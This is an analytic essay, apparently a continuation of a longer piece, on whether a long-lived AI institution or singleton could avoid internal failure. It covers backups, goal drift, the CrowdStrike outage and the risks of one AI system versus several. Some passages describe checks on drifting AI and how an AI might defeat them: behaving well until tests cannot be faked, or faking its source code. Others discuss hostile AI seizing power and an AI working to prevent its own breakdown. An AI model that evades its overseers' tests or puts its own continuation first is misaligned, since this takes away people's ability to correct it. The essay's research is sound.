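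If losses are partly linked, the entity needs more copies, but the approach still works. Suppose half of the copies share a site and always survive or perish together, so that half counts as one copy. The entity would then need 18 copies to be as safe as with ten independent ones, but the number could still grow logarithmically. Falling risk also helps. If each copy's risk falls in inverse proportion to time, a single copy will still disappear eventually, but two copies have a chance of lasting forever.

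### Faults that every copy shares

Now add a common-mode failure, a single cause that disables all copies together, with a probability of one in 10,000 per period. The chance of avoiding it for 10,000 periods is

(1 − 0.0001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

If a shared cause has a one in 10,000 chance of destroying every copy in each period, no number of backups can raise the entity's chance of surviving 100,000 periods above 0.005%. Extra copies soon add little protection. If each copy also has a separate 1% chance of being lost in each period, two copies have a one in 10,000 chance of both being lost this way, which equals the risk from the shared cause. A third copy cuts the chance of losing them all separately to one in a million, so nearly all the remaining danger comes from the shared cause.

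An entity can survive for ever only if its common-mode risk also falls fast enough that the risks from all periods add up to a finite total. If the risk in this example halved every 10,000 periods, the chance of never suffering the failure would be about 14%.

Sandberg and Armstrong expect common-mode failures to be the main danger in practice. Some would come from outside, and others from the backup system itself, which might fail to notice a lost copy or replace it with a broken one. They suggest using several independent backup managers, with a higher-level system to replace any manager that fails. The higher-level system would also need backups, so the arrangement would slowly grow into a tree. They acknowledge that an implementation flaw could still defeat this architecture.

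Copying a program also copies its design flaws, which can make every copy fail in the same way (a common-mode failure). Suppose a program has a bug that halts it when an internal counter reaches a certain value. Every exact copy has the same bug, and if the counters run in step, all the copies may stop on the same day. A checksum will not reveal the bug, because it only confirms that each file is intact. A majority vote will not help either, since all the copies give the same wrong answer. Lei and colleagues' system did catch one software bug, which had overwritten part of a computer's memory, but only because two runs of the same calculation disagreed.

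Backups can also preserve earlier damage. Training systems save checkpoints, or snapshots of the model, so that engineers can return to one after a fault. If a chip has been silently corrupting the model, the checkpoints contain the damage and error correction will keep it intact. Zheng and colleagues estimate that a fault that visibly affects training only once in about 10,000 steps may contaminate ten or more checkpoints before it shows.

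### The case for goals that last millions of years

Finnveden and colleagues think protection against random faults could help an institution competently pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They argue that people could build such an institution if they had artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They claim that this would be feasible, not that anyone is likely to do it. They assume that the designers can make AI systems that share the institution's goals, and that the institution begins with no serious military or economic rival.

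Such an institution would first need a precise record of its goals. Writing preserves too little, because nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would think of a new technology. An AI institution could store entire minds, either AI systems or emulated human brains, and consult them about new cases. Error correction would protect these minds from small faults, and copies in many places would protect them from local accidents.

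No government has lasted anywhere near a million years, but Finnveden and colleagues do not think this is strong evidence against their claim. They attribute past instability to causes that AGI could remove: leaders die and their successors want different things, soldiers join coups, and foreign armies invade, as they did 12 years into Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich". AI officials would not age, and if they truly shared the institution's goals, they would have no reason to rebel. However, the importance of ageing is uncertain. Finnveden and colleagues mention an analysis by Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing.

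### Why goals could still drift

Error correction ensures that a computer stores its data and runs its programs correctly, but a correctly running program can still change an AI's goals. To be useful, the AI has to learn new facts and adjust its rules of thumb. If its goals are spread through those same rules and habits of thought, as human values seem to be, learning may shift them. Goals also depend on concepts that can change. An AI whose task is to preserve democracy may come to understand "democracy" differently as society changes.

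In reply to a reader, Finnveden explained that this problem would mostly disappear if an AI's goals were cleanly separate from the rest of its mind. The institution could keep the goals in a file protected by redundancy and error correction, and let the AI learn freely. Most of the further safeguards he and his colleagues propose would then be unnecessary. He said he had mainly been imagining AI systems without this separation. Present language models seem to lack it. Even with a separate file, the AI would have to interpret the words or concepts in it, so changes elsewhere in its mind might still affect what it did.

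Finnveden and colleagues suggest using earlier copies to check AI systems whose goals might drift. For an important decision, the institution would start a fresh copy of the original AI, tell it the relevant facts and ask for its judgement. This copy would have had no opportunity to drift. Its briefing might still influence it, so the institution could start several copies, give them the evidence in different orders and let them discuss any disagreement.

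Constant resets would make long projects impossible. If an AI engineer needed years of experience with a problem, copies that had spent much less time on it would have to approve each new design. They might not understand every detail, but they could block anything that looked dangerous. The institution could also test the engineer in simulated emergencies and inspect its internal computations for signs of changed goals.

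Another check is a majority vote among AI systems with slightly different experiences. If nine systems each had an independent 5% chance of having drifted, a majority would have drifted in only about one case in 30,000. But voting doesn't remove drift with a common cause. If the same persuasive argument changed all nine systems, they would vote for the new goal.

The institution would also need to tell drift from legitimate learning. Finnveden and colleagues propose warning signs. An experienced AI might plainly contradict a stated goal, or reach different conclusions depending on the order in which it heard the arguments. A less experienced copy might hear a fair summary of the experienced AI's reasoning and recognise that it had broken a rule. If the copies still could not agree, the institution could choose a safe option and keep its AI systems away from that question in future.

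These checks have gaps. Testers cannot simulate everything, so an AI with altered goals might behave well until it encountered something it knew they could not fake. Restoring the original version also restores any mistake in its goals. Finnveden and colleagues accept that they can't identify and exclude every source of drift. They still think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to, and they are most confident about a civilisation that stays on Earth and stagnates completely.

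### Hanson's case for rot

The economist Robin Hanson suggests in *Will World Government Rot?* that large, lasting systems often decay because of the way they change. He is writing about global governance rather than AI, but a singleton would also be a large system without competitors.

Software is his clearest example. Programmers add features and adapt a program to new hardware and customers, often haphazardly, and parts that used to be separate begin to depend on one another. This makes the program less flexible and further changes more expensive. Refactoring, which means reorganising the code without changing what it does, helps only for a while. The owners of a large system almost always end up replacing it with one written from scratch.

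A simple calculation shows how quickly interdependence can raise the cost of change. Suppose that each change to one part requires, on average, m further changes to other parts, and that each of those requires m more. The total number of changes is

1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1/(1 − m), if m is less than 1

When m is 0.5, one intended change requires two changes in total. At 0.9 it requires ten, and at 0.99 it requires 100. If m reaches 1, the repairs never finish. A system could therefore seem manageable for a long time and then become very hard to change after a small further increase in interdependence.

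Hanson sees the same pattern elsewhere. Laws become more complex and interconnected over time, with occasional clean-ups such as Emperor Justinian's restructuring of Roman law. Older firms tend to grow more slowly, and industries with a few large firms innovate less than those with many competitors. Heavy, globally coordinated regulation has made nuclear power more expensive. Civilisations and empires have repeatedly risen and fallen. In December 2023, Hanson added a new study by Scheffer, van Nes, Kemp and Xu, *The vulnerability of aging states*, as evidence that ancient states decayed with time. The study applied survival analysis, a statistical method for studying how long things last, to premodern societies.

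Hanson himself notes that a firm's risk of dying does not seem to depend on its age, so firms are better evidence that old systems stagnate than that they collapse. The study of ageing states supports his argument more directly, but a link between age and failure does not show that interdependence caused the failure. Premodern states also had mortal rulers and hostile neighbours, and Finnveden and colleagues could attribute some of the failures to weaknesses that they expect AGI to remove.

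Hanson also mentions systems that keep growing and improving, such as the biosphere and competitive industries. These consist of many separate units, and new units replace those that fail. He asks, but does not answer, whether global governance is more like these systems than like an ageing organism, and whether keeping it simple and modular would be enough to prevent rot.

### How each side could reply

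Finnveden and colleagues could reply that Hanson's examples are of systems that people change carelessly. An unchanged program will behave the same way in a million years if it runs on equivalent hardware with the same inputs. Human firms often postpone refactoring because programmers are expensive, but an AI institution could have enough cheap labour to refactor its systems continually, or to rewrite them from scratch before they became unmanageable. It could replace most of its systems and keep its goals, just as an organisation can replace a degraded accounting system without changing its purpose.

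The best answer on Hanson's side is that error correction cannot detect rot. A system can become harder to change even if every change is intentional and copied perfectly. The safeguards in *AGI and Lock-in* could make this worse, because the supervisors, testers, interpreters and stored copies all have to work together. A new kind of AI worker might require new tests, supervisors who understand those tests, and earlier copies that can judge those supervisors. Resetting everything to a clean version would remove the accumulated complexity, but also the adaptations that let the system work with its current equipment.

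Replacement is also harder for a singleton. When a firm discards an old program, programmers who are not part of it write the new one. A singleton would have to rebuild itself while still running, with no competitor to take over if that went wrong.

The disagreement is narrower than it appears, because Finnveden and colleagues mainly ask whether goals last, while Hanson asks whether a system can still adapt. An institution could preserve its goals perfectly and slowly lose the ability to pursue them in new circumstances. A civilisation that stayed the same for a million years would support the argument in *AGI and Lock-in*, yet Hanson might reasonably call it rotten. Neither argument has been tested on an AI institution, since none exists.

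### Freezing a system or letting it change

A frozen system gains no new bugs, and its parts do not become more interdependent. If it also stops learning, its goals have little opportunity to drift. But its existing flaws become permanent, and it can't respond to anything its designers failed to foresee. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge this drawback, noting that a civilisation that halted technology too early might be unable to leave Earth before the Sun made the planet uninhabitable.

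A rough model shows the trade-off. Suppose that a system makes r changes a year and that each has a small probability p of introducing a fatal fault. Suppose also that its risk of failing because it is out of date is h/r, so that more frequent changes reduce it. For small risks, the total per year is about

p × r + h/r

This is lowest when r = √(h/p). The table uses p = 0.000001 and h = 0.01, which are only illustrative.

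| Changes per year | Risk from the changes | Risk from being out of date | Total risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 0.101% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001% | 0.101% |

In this model, making each change 100 times safer would let the system change ten times as often and cut its lowest possible risk to a tenth. With the values in the table, even the best choice leaves a risk of 0.02% a year, so a system meant to last indefinitely would have to keep getting better at changing safely, staying up to date, or both. Finnveden and colleagues similarly suggest that an institution could start out stable enough for a few decades and then gradually invest in greater stability.

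Designers could also freeze only the goals and the most important tests, much as Lenat protected a small part of Eurisko. The rest of the system would keep learning, so designers would still need a way to revise the frozen part, perhaps rarely and with the approval of several earlier versions of the system.

If a system updates every copy of itself at once, a bad change becomes a common-mode failure. Updating one copy at a time, with a wait between updates, lets the older copies take over if the new one fails. While the copies differ, they are less likely to fail together, but they can't check one another as easily by simple comparison. A longer wait catches more faults but slows adaptation, and a fault that takes longer than the wait to appear will still reach every copy.

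## Whether internal failure is a civilisational risk

A fault that reaches every copy of an AI could destroy the AI and leave the civilisation around it largely intact. Internal failure is a civilisational risk only if it could lead to extinction or lasting collapse. Whether it could depends as much on the society that uses the system as on the system itself.

### When a breakdown would count

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defines an existential risk as one whose outcome would either annihilate intelligent life that originated on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail" its potential. Bostrom calls a global disaster endurable, rather than existential, if humanity could eventually recover from it, and gives the example of a world war fought with conventional weapons. By this standard, a world that lost its AI, suffered badly for several years and then rebuilt would have gone through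 an endurable disaster, even if millions of people had died.

*Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, points out that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone, across the wide range of environments that people live in, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. The loss of a machine would not do this directly. It could more easily lead to a lasting collapse than to extinction, because far more people are alive now than could live without modern farming and transport.

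The definition also depends on whose loss counts. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves argues that Earth becoming uninhabitable would not be an existential catastrophe if humans, or "relevantly similar successors", lived equally well on other planets. If an AI had replaced humanity and counted as such a successor, its breakdown could itself be an existential catastrophe. But Greaves mentions sentience as well as intelligence, so a machine without experiences might not count. In that case, the catastrophe would have happened when humanity died out, and the AI's later breakdown would add little to the loss.

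As long as people are still alive, the danger depends largely on how much they rely on the system. An AI that runs one company's accounts can fail without endangering anyone outside the company, but the failure of one that runs the power grid, the water supply and food deliveries would endanger people unless they have kept the equipment and skills to run these by hand. Such skills fade if nobody uses them. The AI's goals matter too, because people lose help when a benign AI breaks down but may be safer when a hostile one does. The threat from a hostile AI may remain if its robots and subagents keep running after the central system stops.

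Finally, people have to be able to rebuild before their reserves run out. A city with two weeks of food faces an emergency if deliveries take one week to restart, but if they take two months, many people may starve, including some who know how to make the repairs. A fault that engineers could fix in time in one society might therefore cause a collapse in another.

### If a singleton stopped

Turchin and Denkenberger argue that if a singleton halted, every system it controlled would stop. Their examples include critical infrastructure, brain implants, clouds of microscopic robots and protection against other AIs. People can live for a while without a power grid, but someone whose brain depends on an implant may die as soon as it stops.

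The loss of protection could do harm long after the halt. Turchin and Denkenberger include a category of catastrophe in which an AI's absence or failure to act leaves other dangers unchecked. A society might let a singleton take over detecting new diseases, tracking asteroids and preventing the construction of hostile AIs. If the society had closed the human organisations that used to do this work, it would be less safe after the halt than before it had the singleton.

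A partial halt that leaves robots running unsupervised could be worse than a complete one, because people can rebuild much more easily around inactive machines than hostile ones. In Turchin and Denkenberger's scenario, military drones could start wars, and other robots could evolve into a swarm or a new superintelligence with other goals. Designers could make every robot switch itself off when it loses contact with the central AI, but a brief communication fault might then needlessly shut down services.

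The paper concludes that a halt becomes more dangerous as a singleton becomes more advanced. This is plausible if people hand over more work to the system as it improves, but its power could also grow without people depending on it more. A singleton could be strong enough to prevent wars and still leave farms, hospitals and power stations under human control. Its halt would then remove the protection against war without immediately cutting off food or electricity.

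Turchin and Denkenberger also estimate that AI failures will be most likely and most serious after the first self-improving AI appears and before one or more AIs gain global power. They expect the danger to diminish afterwards, because they think a mature singleton is unlikely to halt.

An AI does not have to be a singleton to cause widespread damage by accident. *Paths to failure*, by O'Connell, Ishan and colleagues, gives the example of an AI-controlled hacking attack that destroys most network-connected infrastructure, although the AI is neither misaligned nor beyond human control. Their map of such paths is preliminary, and they give no probability for this one.

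### One faulty update on 8.5 million computers

A software update in July 2024 showed on a much smaller scale how quickly one faulty change can spread. The security company CrowdStrike sent the update to Windows computers running Falcon, its program for detecting cyberattacks, and caused them to crash. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The effects were broad because many of these devices belonged to organisations that run critical services. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and the outage disrupted banks, ports and emergency services.

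CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch that the company had introduced in February. The definition of a new detection feature listed 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. This did no harm while every rule for the feature accepted any value for the 21st input, because the program then did not read it. The tests and four updates in March and April all used rules of this kind. On July 19, a new rule required a particular value for that input. The program tried to read the missing input, went past the end of its list in memory and crashed the operating system.

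CrowdStrike's automatic validator for such updates also assumed that the program would supply 21 inputs, so it approved the faulty rule. The program had no check to stop it from reading past the end of the list. The fault had survived testing and several months of use, and became dangerous only when a later change triggered it. Yampolskiy fears that faults in self-improving systems could emerge in a similar way.

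The way CrowdStrike distributed the update made the failure worse. According to the company's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), it released new versions of Falcon itself in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The detection rules, which had to keep up with new threats, were not released in stages. CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty rule after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair those that had already crashed.

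In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) explain that someone had to repair each affected computer in person, because it could not be done over the internet. They had been monitoring hospitals' internet connections to detect ransomware attacks, and found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals. Of the 1,098 services they identified as affected, 239 had a direct role in patient care, such as fetal monitoring and access to scans. About 58% of the hospital services they timed recovered within six hours, but about 8% were down for more than two days. They measured whether systems were responding and did not measure how many patients were harmed.

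CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of Falcon installations on Windows were back online by July 24, and about 99% by July 29. The number online normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so recovery was nearly complete after ten days, and the outage was easily endurable by Bostrom's standard.

The recovery depended on things the update had not touched. More than 99% of Windows machines still worked, as did Macs and computers running Linux. Technicians could travel to the broken machines, look up instructions and telephone for help. If a singleton ran the transport, the telephones and the repair robots on the same faulty software, the people trying to restart it might have none of these. The outage is good evidence that a fault can spread faster than people can react, but not that they would be unable to recover.

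CrowdStrike now sends new rules to a small group of computers first and waits for results before sending them further. This would probably have caught the July fault, which crashed machines soon after they received it.

### Failures that harm only the AI, or even help

Many internal failures would be laboratory accidents. About half of the Darwin Gödel Machine's self-edits produced broken agents, which wasted only computing time. If self-modification is as error-prone as its critics think, most systems that fail this way should do so before anyone depends on them.

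Early failures offer less reassurance about the systems that survive. They remove designs whose faults show up quickly, so the faults left in a mature system tend to be ones that testing and experience have not exposed. Falcon had passed its tests and worked properly with four updates of the same kind before it failed. A long record of success also encourages people to rely on a system more, which makes a late failure more damaging.

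The failure of a hostile AI could save people, for example if it crashed while installing a new version of itself before it could seize power. A crash after it had seized power might also free people from it, but they would still have to restore whatever it had taken over. Better backups and error correction would make a good AI more reliable, but they would also make a badly designed one harder to stop. Designers should therefore have strong evidence that a system's goals are right before they make it very hard to destroy.

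A capable AI would also have strong reasons to prevent its own breakdown, since it can't pursue its goals after a fatal fault. It could use the simulated emergencies and other checks that Finnveden and colleagues propose for their institution, starting with tests that need few resources and moving to more demanding ones if the results looked suspicious. If many copies had to learn something important, it could teach a few first and check whether their goals had changed, as in a staged software release. When it built a system more capable than the testers, it could keep the increase in capability small and assign several testers with more computing power to check each decision.

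An agent with good reason to be careful may still be careless. CrowdStrike's business depended on reliable software, but the company released its fastest updates without the precautions it used for slower ones. An AI under attack might also skip tests, because a late defence could be useless. Turchin and Denkenberger also think an AI might halt for philosophical reasons, for example after concluding that its goals are arbitrary. Any backup that reasoned the same way would halt too. This is very speculative, and an AI could keep pursuing its goals even if it accepted that they had no deeper justification.

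The argument that internal failure is not a civilisational risk is therefore strongest for early systems, hostile systems and systems with time to test their changes. It is weakest for a benign singleton that already runs essential services and has to change quickly.

### Threats from outside

Natural disasters are the external threat with the best published estimates. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, estimated how high the natural risk could be from how long humans have already survived. If the risk is a constant μ per year, the chance of surviving t years is

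e^(−μt)

A high risk would make a long record of survival very unlikely. If the risk of extinction were 1 in 14,000 per year, for example, our species would have had less than a one in a million chance of lasting the 200,000 years it has.

| Record of survival | Upper bound per year | Approximate bound per century | Chance of such a record if the risk were at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Our species, 200,000 years | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 140 | About 1 in a million |
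| Our species, 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 870 | About 1 in 10 |
| The genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 8,700 | About 1 in 10 |

These are upper bounds, so the true risk could be much lower. But only survivors can study their own past, which could make that past look safer than it was. Correcting for this bias raises the bounds by less than a factor of two in Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' simplest model of it.

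*AGI and Lock-in* cites an estimate by Toby Ord, who co-wrote the extinction study, that natural existential risk is about 1 in 10,000 this century. This figure includes both extinction and a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. If the risk per century stayed at that level, humanity would have about a 37% chance of avoiding both for a million years.

An AI could be less vulnerable to natural threats than people are. Asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions threaten the whole world mainly because their dust can block sunlight for years and kill plants. Finnveden and colleagues argue that an AI civilisation could survive this with nuclear power or stored energy, and that biological diseases would not affect it. It could also learn to deflect asteroids.

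However, the record of human survival provides little evidence about natural events that damage machines but spare people. A solar storm that could destroy power grids would have done no harm to people who had no grids. An AI would need separate evidence about such hazards. If a disaster killed everyone the AI was supposed to serve, the AI's own survival would not count as success for them.

Human attackers and rival AIs are harder to assess, because there is no long record from which to estimate the risk. Finnveden and colleagues argue that an institution with no serious rivals could use loyal AI systems for every essential job, so that people could not harm it by refusing to work. It could also assign an AI to watch each person. They estimate that renting enough computing power to match or exceed a human brain would cost about $10 an hour at 2022 prices, or about $88,000 a year for each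 person watched. They expect the price to fall a great deal and think much less surveillance might be enough. Most people would have good reason not to want such surveillance.

They are less sure about cybersecurity. An attack might cause worldwide damage where power is highly centralised, but much less where it is not. Cyberattacks also blur the distinction between external and internal risk, because a hacker often succeeds by exploiting a fault that was already there. If a singleton could update all its parts at once, an attacker who gained control of the update system could also change them all at once.

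Rival AIs also link the two kinds of risk. Finnveden and colleagues note that a dominant institution might not understand the actions of an AI more capable than its own, so it might have to stay at the forefront of AI technology. It would then have to keep modifying its own systems, and each modification could introduce a fault. It could avoid this by banning more advanced AI everywhere, but it would need enough surveillance to enforce the ban.

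Alien civilisations are the most remote of these threats. They could be as powerful as a singleton from Earth, or more so, and nobody knows whether it is easier to attack or defend across space. The models that *AGI and Lock-in* relies on suggest that billions of years will probably pass before we see an alien civilisation, so this threat hardly matters for the next few million years.

### How rare would a fatal fault have to be?

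The earlier formula for repeated changes makes it possible to compare internal and external risk. Take an external risk of 1 in 10,000 per century and an AI that makes 1,000 major changes per century. If each change has a probability p of introducing a fatal fault that nobody catches, internal risk is lower than external risk only if

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ < 1/10,000

For such small risks, the left side is almost exactly 1,000 × p, so p must be below 1 in 10 million. The external figure matches Ord's estimate of natural risk to humanity, but the number of changes is invented, and nobody knows p. The inputs are illustrative, and the table shows how much the result depends on them.

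| External risk per century | Highest p with 100 changes per century | With 1,000 changes | With 100,000 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in a million | About 1 in 10 million | About 1 in a billion |

The top row could describe a period in which rivals or attackers are still a serious danger. A system could then take a hundred times as much risk with each change before internal failure became the larger danger, though this wouldn't make the changes any safer.

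For civilisational risk, the calculation needs one more factor, because a fault that is fatal to the AI may not be fatal to civilisation. Let c be the probability that the AI's breakdown causes extinction or lasting collapse. The internal contribution to civilisational risk is then about

1,000 × p × c

If c is 1%, the break-even value of p rises from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000. Keeping human-run hospitals, stores of food and people who can operate a power grid would lower c, so it could reduce the danger as much as better programming would.

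The probability p applies only to faults that remain after testing. Suppose one change in 1,000 contains a fatal fault before anyone checks it. For p to be 1 in 10 million, the checks may miss only one such fault in 10,000. Four independent checks that each missed 10% of these faults would achieve this. If all four relied on the same mistaken assumption, as CrowdStrike's validator and the feature definition did, they could all miss the same fault and would provide much less protection than independent checks.

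By the method that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used for humanity, with their looser one in ten standard, a single AI would have to run for about 2.3 million years without a fatal failure to support a bound as low as 1 in 10,000 per century from experience alone. Simulated tests could provide evidence sooner, but only about situations that the simulation represented well. It is therefore unknown whether internal risk is higher or lower than natural risk.

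### When external rivals disappear

Since a singleton has no serious rivals, internal failure may account for most of the risk that remains. For example, if a system faces a 1% risk per century from rivals and attackers, 0.1% from internal failure and 0.01% from natural disasters, internal failure makes up about 9% of the total risk. If the system becomes a singleton and the risk from rivals and attackers falls to zero, internal failure's share rises to about 91%.

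Internal failure is no more likely in this example than it was before, and the total risk has fallen from about 1.1% to 0.11%. Internal failure's larger share of the total risk is a good reason for a singleton to spend more of its effort on internal safety, but it is not evidence that becoming a singleton was a mistake.

Without competitors, a singleton might face less internal risk. It would have less reason to take the risky paths that Turchin and Denkenberger warn about, so it could make fewer changes and test them for longer. But Hanson argues that people in large political systems become freer to fight among themselves, seek private advantage and suppress dissent as outside competition weakens. An AI with conflicting subagents could have a similar problem, though one with well-aligned parts might avoid it.

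Hanson also warns that global governance becomes "a single point of failure for the globe", which increases the risks of global suicide and of an entrenched totalitarian regime. Bostrom makes the same point about singletons: "All the eggs are in one basket." A single point of failure makes a failure more damaging, but doesn't determine how likely it is. Hanson lists suppressing wars between states and dealing with global problems such as warming among the benefits of global governance. A singleton could therefore lower the total risk and still leave a civilisation unable to recover if a failure did occur.

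### One system or several

Several independent systems could provide that second chance, because one could take over if another failed. But the systems could also go to war with each other. O'Connell and colleagues think such a war could destroy most of the technical infrastructure that supply chains rely on and cause civilisation to collapse.

A simple model shows how these effects pull against each other. Suppose that each system has a 1% chance per century of failing internally, independently of the others, and that civilisation survives as long as one system still works. Suppose also that each pair of systems has a 0.1% chance per century of starting a war that destroys civilisation. With n systems there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the total risk is approximately

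0.01ⁿ + 0.001 × n(n − 1)/2

| Number of systems | Risk that all fail internally | Risk of war | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0 | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.11% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 5 | Almost 0 | 1% | 1% |

In this example, a second system removes most of the risk, but each further system adds more risk from war than it removes from internal failure. Five systems are about as dangerous as one. The numbers are invented, and if war between two systems had a 2% chance of destroying civilisation, a single system would be safer.

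The model also assumes that the systems are independent. Systems that use the same chips, training data or security software could suffer a common-mode failure. Even if faults were independent, a surviving system would need enough spare capacity to take over the essential work, access to the machines, and instructions for running them. Two AIs that each controlled half of the world's power stations would provide little redundancy if neither could run the other's half.

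O'Connell and colleagues doubt that several powerful AIs could coexist for long. Their "singleton attractor hypothesis" is that all AI systems will eventually converge on a single utility function. If AIs could improve themselves without limit but at different speeds, power would shift to the fastest. They argue that this AI would gain nothing by cooperating with less intelligent AIs that had other goals, because it could acquire any of their skills.

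This last step needs more support. A leader with limited time and equipment may still benefit from trade with a less capable partner, just as a surgeon who types quickly may benefit from employing a typist. But trade is safe for the weaker side only if the leader can't easily take that side's resources. The hypothesis also assumes that improvement has no practical limit and that no AI could enforce an agreement to stay roughly equal. No one has established either assumption.

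Well-intentioned AIs could still come into conflict. Turchin and Denkenberger imagine one AI that cares only about humans and another that cares about all living beings on Earth. People might do well under either, but the two could fight over how to treat animals. Turchin and Denkenberger mention a proposal from MIRI researchers that such AIs could show each other their source code and agree on a combined utility function, but object that an AI could fake its code. A combined goal would also remove some of the independence that made having several systems attractive, because a mistake in it would affect them all.
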